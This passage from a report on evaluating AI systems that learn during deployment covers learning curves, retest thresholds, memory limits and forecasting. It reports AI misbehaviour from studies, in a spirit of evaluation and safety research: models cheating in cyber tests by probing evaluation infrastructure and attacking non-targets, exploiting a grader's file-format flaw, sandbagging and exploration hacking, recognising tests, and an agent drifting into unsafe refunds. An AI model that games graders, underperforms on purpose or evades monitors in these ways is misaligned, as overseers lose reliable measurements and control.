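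Retrieval can also fail by returning a similar but wrong note. In one case, an agent had to check the statistics in a research paper, and its memory system returned a record of an earlier success with the same paper, where the task had been to match the paper's method to its code. The agent skipped the arithmetic checks and scored 0.333 out of 1. One case isn't enough to tell how common the problem is, but in the puzzle series described earlier, agent software also usually failed to show GLM-5.3 Flash the right rule.

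The evaluator should be able to tell from the memory log whether the agent failed to write, receive or follow the right note. The evaluator can then put that note directly into the prompt, and if scores jump, the original curve was too low. The evaluator can also remove notes one at a time, as Huang and Ma did, to check whether some are lowering scores and keeping the curve flat.

### Short series and thin feedback

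A curve can stay flat for a long time before it rises. Tan and colleagues trained a small model's weights during the research series, using a method in which the model makes extra private attempts at each task and grades them itself. They tested it on separate research tasks along the way:

| Tasks completed | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21.3 |
| 100 | 21.9 |
| 200 | 28.1 |
| 300 | 32.6 |
| 500 | 34.6 |
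| 1,800 | 41.2 |

An evaluator who stopped after 100 tasks would have reported no learning, because the first 100 results show no sign of the later rise. The only remedy is to continue at least one series far beyond the point where the scores look settled. If that is too expensive, the evaluator can't identify the ceiling.

Poor feedback can also flatten a learning curve. The small model gained about 11 points after 300 tasks with written comments, but only about 8 after 320 tasks with just a numerical score. It still gained 7 points without any user feedback, because its method let it build its own grading criteria from the task. An agent without such a method may depend much more on user feedback.

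A learning curve can be flat because the feedback had too little detail for the model to learn from. Evaluators can check for this by repeating part of the test series with detailed feedback, such as complete error messages. If scores rise only in that version, the original curve was flat because of the limited feedback. This matters for cyber tests because an attacker with a private copy of the target can get as much detail as they like.

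### Scores that rise without more skill

Memorised answers can make a learning curve too flat or too steep. If the model saw test items in training, its scores have little room to rise, which can hide real learning. If the agent saves answers during the series, its scores rise on repeated items but fall back on new variants. Searching the saved notes for the answers is a quick way to check for this, but it won't work for a system that learns by updating its weights.

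When answers have leaked, an agent tends to submit correct ones after too little work. For example, it might submit a complete repair without examining the faulty code. To detect leaks, evaluators can plant a distinctive wrong answer in a file the agent has no legitimate reason to open. An agent that submits that answer must have used the file.

If later tasks are easier, scores rise even in the stateless run. Reordering the tasks shows how much of the curve comes from their order. Another solution is to give the agent the same separate test at every stage, as Tan and colleagues did. Their agent's final score was 41.2 with the original task order and 40.7 with a different one, so order made little difference there.

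A gain can also come from a weak baseline or a flaw in the grading. Tan and colleagues found that their grader could give partial credit for plain text saved with a Word file extension. Models exploited this more and more during training, so the researchers added an automatic check that gives zero to any submission with a missing or malformed file.

### Prohibited shortcuts in cyber tests

Cyber tests are especially open to shortcuts because the model's task is to break into systems. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model AISI examined tried to cheat, though none had been prompted to. AISI counts an action as cheating if it takes a shortcut to the goal by going outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the evaluation software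 for answers.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* covers five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and reports a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more. In the most striking case, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

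These figures count attempts to cheat. AISI believes that no undetected cheating affected its published capability results, for which its staff read transcripts by hand. To study cheating, AISI also used another AI model to check each run's reasoning and actions. This monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

Simpler checks worked badly. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the shortcut. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

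Memory could make shortcuts a bigger problem, because an agent has to find one only once. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of discovering a working shortcut in any episode, and otherwise always fails. Without memory, its success rate stays at 5%. With memory, it can save the shortcut and reuse it, so about 64% of copies of the agent will have it after 20 episodes (1 − 0.95²⁰). This would look like a large gain in skill, so comparing runs with and without memory would not rule out shortcuts.

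A model that cheats in one episode may save the shortcut to memory and use it again, so evaluators have to read the saved notes as well as the transcripts. They should score a cheated episode as zero, restore the memory from before that episode, and continue from there.

Clear rules also help. OpenAI reports that in a simulated cyber test run by AISI, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it more explicitly. OpenAI also planted decoy targets in the software surrounding some very hard cyber tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, though OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show how Astra would treat other boundaries. An evaluator could place decoys throughout a learning series to see whether shortcuts become more common with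 experience.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave differently from how it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell the difference, by showing them transcripts of tests and of real use and asking which were which. Given one of each, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

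Because the researchers asked directly, these figures show whether models can recognise a test, not how often they think about being tested during a task. Another measure is how often models mention it unprompted. In OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The safety evaluator Apollo Research found much higher rates for Astra in its deception tests, at 41.1% with high reasoning effort and 50.6% with maximum effort. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

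METR (2026) also observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation in GPT-5.6 Sol. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model's outputs so often stated that it was being tested.

It is much less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's results. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot control, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. But the model may have suspected a test more often when the danger was obvious, which could explain some of the difference. In one episode, it decided that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and carried out the unsafe instruction anyway.

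*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. In other experiments it cites, changing a model's internal awareness of a test did shift its behaviour. These findings are compatible if a model can recognise a test without writing about it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points to evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. So neither a high rate of recognition nor silence about the test is enough to establish whether a learning curve is valid.

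Most of this evidence concerns conduct rather than skill, and none of it comes from tracking a system as it learns. A model could well become more likely to recognize a test during a series, because the episodes tend to share a format. A bend in the curve might then come from a change in what the model believes about its situation. An evaluator should plot the share of episodes with voiced suspicion beside the scores, and redraw the curve without those episodes. OpenAI ran a similar check for misconduct. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol across all tasks, and about 57% fewer after OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had voiced awareness. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, though awareness that a model didn't voice still could.

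OpenAI suggests treating an evaluation in which the model reasons a lot about graders and monitors much like one whose questions leaked into training. Its researchers also warn that this kind of reasoning may not stay legible as training continues. The better remedy is a more realistic test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment. Li and colleagues recommend publishing how easily models recognise a test alongside its results, which would be useful for learning series too.

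### Holding back from learning

A model could also keep its learning curve flat on purpose. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studies this in reinforcement learning, where a model tries different actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. If the model avoids the successful actions, training has nothing to strengthen, and the model appears to lack the ability.

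Jang and colleagues trained models to behave this way so that they could study it. One model passed about 65% of coding tests in ordinary conditions but only about 20% when the task appeared to be part of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning did not close the gap. In a biology experiment, a model improved in the ordinary condition and got worse in the other, even though training rewarded correct answers in both.

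Leading models that had not received this special training could reason explicitly about holding back if they had enough information about their training. Their tendency to act on such reasoning was more limited than their ability to plan. The study therefore shows that holding back is possible, but not that it has lowered the results of any released model. It also didn't test agents that learn through notes, although such an agent could in principle avoid writing down or using what works.

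The most useful warning sign is a system that learns quickly on a harmless series but doesn't improve on a dangerous-looking one with the same structure. The evaluator should then check first for refusals and next for deliberate underperformance. Jang and colleagues found that monitors could detect their specially trained models, and that training on good examples quickly restored the hidden ability. If performance recovers quickly after too few examples to teach the skill, this suggests that the model already had it. Monitors may be less reliable with stronger models, since OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when instructed to.

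### When the test becomes practice

Testing a system that learns can change it, because each test question is another episode it can learn from. A long test may provide more practice than the period it is supposed to measure.

System A from the earlier example starts at a success rate of 0.10 and needs 14 episodes to reach 0.35. Suppose an evaluator leaves its memory on throughout and gives it five test tasks before practice, five more after five practice episodes, and another five after ten. If a test task teaches as much as a practice episode, the system has had 20 episodes of experience when the last test begins. Its success rate is then 0.42, which the evaluator attributes to only ten episodes. The true rate after ten episodes is 0.30. The system also passes 0.35 during the second test, after only five practice episodes.

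The system can also learn what tests look like. It might note that a folder appears only when someone is about to score its work, or that a task with an unusually tidy network ends with a hidden marker. Later tests would then measure a system that has prepared for them, which is one reason Barez doubted that continuous testing could keep results up to date. The problem is worse in a dangerous domain, because testing may leave a deployed system more skilled than before.

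To keep tests from affecting what the system later learns, the evaluator runs them on copies. At each measuring point, the evaluator saves the system's complete state, including its context, notes, skill files, machine and weights. Each test task gets its own copy, which can use its memory normally during the task. The evaluator records the score and deletes the copy, and the original continues from the saved state. Copies must not write to a shared memory store, and the provider must keep the test transcripts out of later training.

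The people running the study can also leak test results into the agent by adjusting its memory software after each result, which gradually tunes the software to the test. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026), a paper on robots that keep learning, recommends separating the feedback used for development from the evidence used for decisions, and keeping audit results out of the learning process.

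When a product doesn't let outsiders copy its state, the evaluator can instead give many separate accounts the same practice, test each account once, and never use it again. This is expensive, since a curve with five points and 20 runs at each would need 100 accounts. With either method, the system can still learn during practice what tests look like. Presenting practice and test tasks in the same form as ordinary work reduces that problem.

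### A checklist for someone else's curve

How much a fault matters depends on the claim the curve is meant to support. If a developer cites a flat curve as a reason to release a system, a reader should look hardest for anything that could have held the scores down. Undetected shortcuts or tests that left traces in the system's memory can make the whole curve meaningless, while most other problems only add uncertainty.

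| Question | If the answer is no, the curve may be |
|---|---|
| Did the tester switch on the learning channels that real users or attackers would have? | Too low |
| Do logs show that the agent wrote useful notes, received them at the right time and followed them? | Too low |
| Did at least one series continue long after the scores seemed to level off? | Too low |
| Did some runs include detailed feedback? | Too low |
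| Did the system learn about as well on a dangerous-looking series as on a matched harmless one? | Too low |
| Did the stateless runs use the same tasks and budget, with enough repeats for a sound baseline? | Too high or too low |
| Did the tester vary the task order or use the same separate test at every stage? | Too high or too low |
| Did the improvement carry over to new variants? | Too high |
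| Did someone check the transcripts and the saved memory for leaks and shortcuts? | Too high |
| Does the report show how often the system suspected a test, and its scores without those episodes? | Too high or too low |
| Did the tester use copies and discard them? | Usually too high |
| Does the report show individual runs and the uncertainty in each estimate? | More certain in appearance than in fact |

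## Setting thresholds and retest dates from learning measurements

Even a learning curve that passes every check does not determine how much learning should call for stronger safeguards or how soon the evaluator should test again. Developers' policies and European rules set out how to make both decisions for ordinary test scores, but give much less guidance on systems that improve through use.

### What the current rules require

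Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Under this policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model it has on public release. The policy also calls for a separate analysis between reports if Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, or if it finds that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed in public.

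Both triggers compare one model with others, so neither would probably be set off if a released model's memory stores filled up over four months. The next Risk Report could still cover what the model had learned. Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, but the policy has no detailed standard for drawing out a model's full ability and no rule for learning after release.

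The High and Critical levels that OpenAI applied to Astra come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Version 2 dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Testers try to approximate the most that a plausible attacker could get out of a model, using the best available supporting software and a version that rarely refuses. OpenAI sets no fixed interval between tests. It retests when an update brings an unexpectedly large gain, or when a significant change in deployment invalidates the old results. Switching on a shared memory could count as such a change, but the gradual filling of that memory probably would not.

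Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in the versions published in 2025, comes closer to a rule about future ability. For each capability threshold, the company sets a lower alert threshold, meant to give warning if a model might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. Testers give the model supporting software similar to what likely products would use. If progress is fast, the company may test more often or lower the alert threshold. The framework does not specify how to account for what a system learns from its users.

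The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires companies that sign to leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainties such as improvements in capability after the assessment. Their tests must match the efforts of realistic attackers and the expected conditions of use.

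The Code also requires lighter tests at trigger points, which a company can define by time, computing, user access or other measures. The Code's examples don't include how much experience a model has had, but a company may still use it. Companies must update their report to the EU's AI Office when a model's capabilities change materially. For their most capable models, they must update it at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

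Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so a clause from 2025 may no longer apply.

### What earlier versions required

Several superseded policies had firmer schedules, based on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first, from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. From October 2024 until early 2026, Anthropic's policy set the testing interval at a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements from later training and similar work. Effective compute measures how much a developer has trained a model, so it doesn't change when a deployed system learns by saving notes.

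Anthropic used to retest every three months. It lengthened the interval after finishing one round of tests three days late and finding that some tests had lacked basic steps, such as taking the best of several answers. Frequent testing can therefore produce worse tests. A learning series takes longer than a snapshot, so requiring one every month could also lower test quality.

### Five systems and three alarms

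An evaluator could use learning data to set a threshold on the skill a system reaches after a stated amount of experience, or on its learning rate. The evaluator could also keep the ordinary threshold for a fresh system and leave a safety margin below it to allow for later learning.

The five invented systems below show how these designs differ. Systems A and B come from the earlier learning-curve example, and the danger level is again a success rate of 0.35. The skill alarm goes off if a system reaches 0.35 within 100 relevant episodes. The rate alarm goes off if the learning rate is 0.03 or more per episode. The margin alarm goes off if a system with an empty memory scores at least 0.20, which is 0.15 below the danger level.

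| System | Starting success rate | Ceiling | Learning rate | Episodes to threshold | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 14 | Skill, rate |
| B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 47 | Skill, margin |
| C | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Never | Rate |
| D | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.00035 | About 2,000 | None |
| E | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | Never | Margin |

Measuring **skill after experience** raises no false alarms in the table because that skill is what matters. Real tests are noisier. If a system's true success rate after practice is 0.25, a test with 20 learning runs, each ending in one attempt, will measure a rate of 0.35 or more about 21% of the time.

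The more serious weakness is that system D looks harmless after 100 episodes, when its success rate is about 0.12. The length of the test has to reflect how much relevant experience a system could gather before the next test, or how much an attacker could buy with their adaptation budget. Long tests can be expensive. At $85 an episode, the price of a long cyber-range run with Opus 4.6, 20 learning runs of 100 episodes cost $170,000, and 20 runs of 2,000 episodes cost $3.4 million. If the episodes are instead harmless tasks at about 80 cents each, roughly what Philip and colleagues paid with Opus 5, the longer test costs about $32,000.

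A developer that wants a low result can fill the series with episodes that teach little, or choose a memory system that suits the model poorly. An outside evaluator should therefore choose the series and check the memory logs.

A threshold on the learning rate might need only a short test, but the early rate can be a poor guide to danger. System C, which never becomes dangerous, at first improves faster than system A, by 0.03 per episode against 0.025. A longer run would show C levelling off at 0.20, but by then the evaluator has measured the skill that C reaches and no longer needs the rate to judge the danger.

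Rates are also the easiest of these measures to game. If a developer splits each episode into ten smaller ones, A's rate per episode falls from 0.05 to about 0.005 without any change in the system. A threshold on gain per episode has a worse problem, because a system can drop below it while becoming more dangerous. If the developer trains A before the test until it starts at 0.55, the system is far above the danger level, but its initial gain falls to 0.0025 per episode because it has so little left to learn.

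**A margin below the ordinary threshold** is the easiest option because it can use scores that developers already collect. In the table, it flags E, which learns nothing, and misses A, which learns a great deal. Widening the margin to 0.25 would catch A and D as well as B, but would still falsely flag E.

The width of the buffer is hard to choose. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer for future scaling, but the company later acknowledged that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence. Another version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, no longer in force, instead allowed release under existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That wording leaves room for judgment, but a developer that wants to release a model could interpret it in its own favor.

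Learning tests could provide a better basis for the margin. If 95% of learning histories on comparable systems added no more than 0.25 to the score after a realistic amount of use, 0.25 would be a defensible margin, though it would need revising as memory systems improved. The margin also depends on an accurate starting score, which a developer could understate by testing the fresh system carelessly.

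A company can also act before it has a precise number, as OpenAI did with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. If a company acts whenever it cannot rule out a capability, its margin is wider when the evidence is more uncertain. The same rule would suit learning tests in which the ceiling is unknown.

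The designs work best together. A wide margin can serve as a low-effort first screen, and a test of skill after experience can then separate dangerous systems from false alarms such as E. The learning rate is more useful for deciding when to retest a system than whether it is dangerous.

### Retesting by experience instead of by date

System D raised none of the original alarms, yet it crosses the danger level after about 2,000 relevant episodes. How soon that happens depends on how many copies of the system learn from the same memory. Suppose each instance completes ten relevant episodes a day:

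| | One user's private memory | A store shared by 50 instances |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant episodes per day | 10 | 500 |
| Days to reach 2,000 episodes | 200 | 4 |
| Episodes by day 30 | 300 | 15,000 |
| Success rate on day 30 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

A monthly retest works well for the private memory. At the day 180 retest, the success rate is about 0.33, which gives the developer 20 days' warning. With the shared store, the first monthly retest comes 26 days after the system crosses the danger level, and by then the system has learned nearly everything it will learn. A six-monthly report would come even later.

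The model, the tasks and the learning curve are the same in both cases, so an evaluator should set the interval in episodes and convert it into days for each deployment:

days between tests = episodes between tests ÷ (number of instances × relevant episodes per instance per day)

Testing every 500 episodes means testing the private memory every 50 days and the shared store every day. In either case, the test at 1,500 episodes would show a success rate of about 0.30, 500 episodes before the estimated crossing at 2,000. If the 95% interval for that estimate started at 1,200, the evaluator should plan around 1,200, because the test at 1,500 might come too late to give a warning.

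Testing also takes time. METR spent ten business days on its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5. During two weeks of testing, the shared store would gain another 7,000 episodes, so the results would describe an outdated version of the system. To prevent this, the operator could stop agents from writing to the store until the results arrived. Even daily tests would be too slow for a very large pool, since 5,000 instances sharing a store would complete 2,000 relevant episodes in just under an hour.

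### Do pooled episodes teach as much?

The example assumes that agents learn as much from an episode in a shared store as a single agent learns from one in its own sequence, which may well be wrong. An agent that works through 50 episodes in a row can build on the previous 49 in its last attempt. If 50 agents each complete one episode at the same time, many of them may discover the same fact. They can also damage one another's notes, as happened in Anthropic's legal task. On the other hand, 50 users will probably bring more varied problems than one user, and variety may help the agents find rules that apply widely.

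The conclusion holds even if the assumed worth of a pooled episode is fairly far off. If a pooled episode were worth only a fifth of a successive one, the shared store would cross the danger level after 20 days, still before the first monthly retest. That retest would come in time only if pooled episodes were worth less than about 13% of successive ones.

An evaluator can estimate how much a pooled episode counts relative to a successive one by using a series of harmless tasks. In one group, each agent would complete 500 episodes in sequence and keep private notes. In another, 50 agents would complete ten episodes each and share a store of notes. The evaluator would then freeze each memory and give it to a fresh agent taking the same test. If the shared notes produced the same skill as private notes from 250 episodes, each pooled episode would count as about half a successive one. The ratio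 might change with the size of the pool, so a result for 50 agents might not apply to 5,000.

Providers also have to decide which episodes to count. Most of what a general assistant does teaches it nothing about attacking networks, so counting every conversation would trigger retests far too often. But if providers counted only explicit hacking, they would miss what an agent learned from patching software. Transfer tests could provide rough weights for different kinds of work. Until those weights exist, providers could reasonably count all security-related work in full.

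Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes another trigger for retesting. Regulators could require a system to stay within a measurable distance of the state that evaluators tested, and to be evaluated again whenever it drifts too far. He also suggests logging what a system learns and reporting how long its evaluation should remain valid. His proposals concern weight changes, and he acknowledges that none is fully developed. Applied to memory, a drift limit could respond to a single discovery that transformed what the agents could do, which a count of episodes would not detect. But a large change in the notes may be harmless and a small one dangerous, so the distance would have to reflect performance on relevant tasks. An operator could use both triggers and retest when either was reached.

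### A threshold met on expected progress

Retesting still happens only after a system changes. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research shows how a rule can take effect earlier. The threshold concerns how fast successive models improve, not what a released system learns from its users, but in both cases the evidence meant to warn of a change can come after it.

Under Anthropic's policy, a company-wide acceleration meets the threshold if Anthropic can "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, the automation of research could plausibly account for much of the increase, and continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if better algorithms and more computing normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled rate produces an 81-fold gain (nine times nine). Models that could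 replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold on 10 November 2026, in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for its planned share sale. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic had warned investors in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. Anthropic based the November determination on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

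One day before the filing, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the assessment is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

The observed evidence was very close to the threshold of a twofold acceleration. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.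 Under a rule based only on observation, a major safety decision would have depended on the difference between 1.97 and 2, which is surely smaller than the measurement error.

In OpenAI's framework, by contrast, one way for a model to reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement is to produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. This makes a false alarm unlikely, but the evidence would be complete only after several months of very fast progress. OpenAI therefore pairs this criterion with a leading indicator, a research agent that outperforms human scientists.

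A forecast is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Zinner reports that forecasts for future models were among the missing material. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a real concern, but the redactions leave the public able to see the conclusion and little of the reasoning.

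Anthropic conceded in its policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In April it clarified that the threshold meant a doubling in the pace of progress rather than in researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases in which AI tools only prevented progress from slowing down.

The same approach would be easier to apply to learning during deployment, because the forecast needs fewer inputs. An evaluator would treat the threshold as met if, based on the learning curve and expected use, the system was predicted to cross it before the next retest. If 50 instances of system D shared a store and retests were monthly, the threshold would count as met on the day of release. The evaluator should publish the curve, the expected number of relevant episodes per day and the date the system is predicted to cross the threshold, with an interval for each. Anyone could then compare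 the forecast with what happened, and the developer could relax the safeguards if the predicted learning did not appear.

Development can continue after a model meets a threshold early. Anthropic's plans for its research threshold include comprehensive logs of critical AI development, ambitious security projects and systematic tests of its models' alignment. If a Risk Report covers models past this threshold and leaves out information that outside researchers would need, Anthropic must also obtain an external review. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a separate policy on the pace of research.

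### If every capable model learns fast

A likely objection to any threshold for learning rate is that all leading models will exceed it. Models from several companies already learn the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 well. A threshold that every new model exceeds does not help anyone decide which ones need more care. Developers would soon treat it as a formality, or regulators would raise it until new models no longer exceeded it.

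This is a strong argument against using the rate to decide whether to release a model. It is weaker if crossing the threshold triggers a safeguard that a developer can reasonably adopt every time. A system needs experience to acquire a dangerous skill through use, so the safeguard can limit how much experience the system keeps or shares. The developer could lift the limit once longer tests showed that the system's skill levelled off at a safe point.

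For example, if the operator erased all of System D's learning after every 500 relevant episodes, its success rate would not rise above about 0.18.

| Limit | Effect on system D | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Erase each private memory after 500 relevant episodes | The success rate stays at or below 0.18 | The user saves the notes elsewhere and pastes them back |
| Give each user a private store instead of a common one | The crossing takes 200 days instead of 4 | One user runs many agents and combines their notes |
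| Let agents read the common store but not write to it | Agents gain only what reviewers have approved | Reviewers approve a lesson without recognising its use in attacks |
| Keep security lessons out of the common store | Agents can still share lessons from other work | A general lesson turns out to help with attacks |

Erasure has to include anything the system has made from its notes. If an agent has condensed 500 episodes into a skill file or a working script, deleting the original notes removes very little ability. If a system learns through its weights, the operator would have to restore the tested version. Barez suggests instead freezing the parts of such a system that hold safety behaviour while other parts learn. That could protect refusals but would not by itself prevent the system from gaining a dangerous skill.

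Limits on memory are not yet a standard safeguard. For models that could help a novice make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic's listed protections include filters on requests and answers, access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security for the model weights. None of these restricts what a model may remember. Anthropic could add such a limit under its existing policy. If it described a limit on shared memory in a Risk Report, it would be committing to keep its practices in line with that description or report noteworthy changes.

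An evaluator would need to test the limit like any other safeguard. The evaluator would repeat the learning series with the limit switched on and give a separate team a fixed budget to get around it, for example by hiding lessons in ordinary project files. If the team's agents learned nearly as fast as agents without the limit, the developer could not count the limit as protection.

A provider cannot enforce such limits on anyone who runs an open-weight model or keeps an agent's notes outside the provider's service. For these deployments, the evaluator has to assume that the system will keep everything it learns, and base the threshold on the skill it could reach within an attacker's budget.

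Limits also work better for slow learners than for fast ones, which weakens them as a reply to the objection about fast learners. System A needs only 14 relevant episodes to cross the danger level, and the lower end of its interval is nine. At ten episodes a day, it might be unsafe even if the operator erased its memory every night, and a single long session could provide enough practice without any stored notes. The developer should treat a system like A as though it had reached the threshold before learning anything in deployment, and rely on safeguards that work however much it has learned, such as blocking dangerous requests and restricting who can use it.

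## Forecasting and monitoring changes after release

Operators who use a learning curve to set a retest date assume that the live system will learn about as fast as the test copies did. In real use, it may soon start to change differently from those copies. Its refusals can change along with its skills, and an agent that has become better at attacking networks is more dangerous if it has also become more willing to attack them. Operators therefore need ways to predict these changes and to detect the ones they didn't predict.

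### Simulated histories and forecasts

Ideally, evaluators would retest a system after every change. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn separately from each user, so they propose combining simulation before release with forecasting afterwards.

Before release, evaluators put many copies of the system through long simulated histories. They write some of the tasks, including hostile ones. Others come from simulated users who react to what the system does, and a copy may choose its own next task if the real product can. Each copy learns through the same channels as the product. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause learning, test the copy's abilities and safety behaviour, then resume it. The results show which states the system can reach and how often typical use leads to each.

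Suppose evaluators give 200 copies of a coding agent 300 episodes each, testing every copy at the start and after every 50 episodes. Excluding tests, the 60,000 episodes would cost $48,000 at the earlier price of 80 cents for a harmless episode, or $5.1 million at $85 for a long cyber-range run. Most simulated histories will therefore have to consist of cheap, harmless work.

The same data can train a monitor for live systems. Each training example combines a copy's state at one pause, the tasks that followed, and its test results at a later pause. Seven tests of each copy provide 21 examples, or 4,200 for all 200 copies, though examples from the same copy overlap. Given a live agent's current state and likely next tasks, the monitor might forecast a 20% chance that the agent's success rate on a stand-in attack will pass 0.35 within 50 episodes. The forecasts have to be calibrated, so about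 a fifth of the agents that receive this forecast should pass 0.35 in that time. Pacchiardi and colleagues also want the monitor to warn when an agent becomes harder to predict or when someone seems to be steering it.

Nobody appears to have built the whole system. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) takes a small step towards it by training a model to read one reasoning trace from another model and predict, for example, whether that model would give the same answer if run again. The forecaster beat simpler methods and also worked on related models without further training. But one reasoning trace contains far less history than months of accumulated notes, so the result provides little evidence about long-range forecasts.

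### When tiny differences grow

Forecasting works only if similar agents with similar experience stay similar. Imagine two copies of a coding agent that do the same work. On the first day, a security scanner times out for one copy, which notes that the scanner is unreliable and writes its own. It improves that tool every week, learning a lot about software flaws. The other copy keeps using the standard scanner. After three months, the timeout has led to a large difference in their skills.

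If such differences grow exponentially, better measurement helps little. If a difference between two agents doubles every ten episodes, a gap of 0.001 in success rate grows to 0.1 in about 66 episodes. A gap that starts a thousand times smaller takes only about 100 episodes longer to reach 0.1.

Weather forecasts fail at long range because small errors in measuring the starting conditions grow over time. AI evaluators have one advantage over meteorologists, since they can copy an agent's notes exactly. But they can't know what users will ask next, and the model's randomness can cause two identical copies to behave differently.

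Pacchiardi and colleagues treat the severity of this problem as an open empirical question. Some evidence suggests that averages are more predictable than individual paths. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that office assistants gave more unsafe replies as their memories grew. The amount of stored material mattered more than its order. When the researchers shuffled the assistants' past work, the rise persisted in several of the eight memory designs, although it shrank substantially in one that stores memories in a tree.

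### End states that a simulation never finds

An agent may also settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour, and the simulated histories may lead to only some of them. An experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* shows how an agent could enter a bad pattern. A customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds of simulated conversations, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with high ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed.

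If generous refunds keep earning high ratings, a copy that has started giving them will keep doing so. A copy that never meets a customer who rewards generous refunds may stay careful indefinitely, and a simulation with only reasonable customers would produce only careful copies. The experiment used just ten test queries at each measurement, so it shows that careful behavior can collapse abruptly but not how often this happens.

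One simulated history that ends badly is enough to prove that a system can become dangerous, provided that the simulated experience could occur in reality, but no number of histories that end well can prove that it is safe. If 200 simulated histories all end well, the true share of bad ones could still be as high as about 1.5% (the upper end of a 95% interval), which would mean 15,000 dangerous systems among a million users. This limit holds only if the simulated histories are a fair sample of real ones. They are not a fair sample of the histories that attackers create, because attackers search for the rare sequences of inputs that make a system dangerous.

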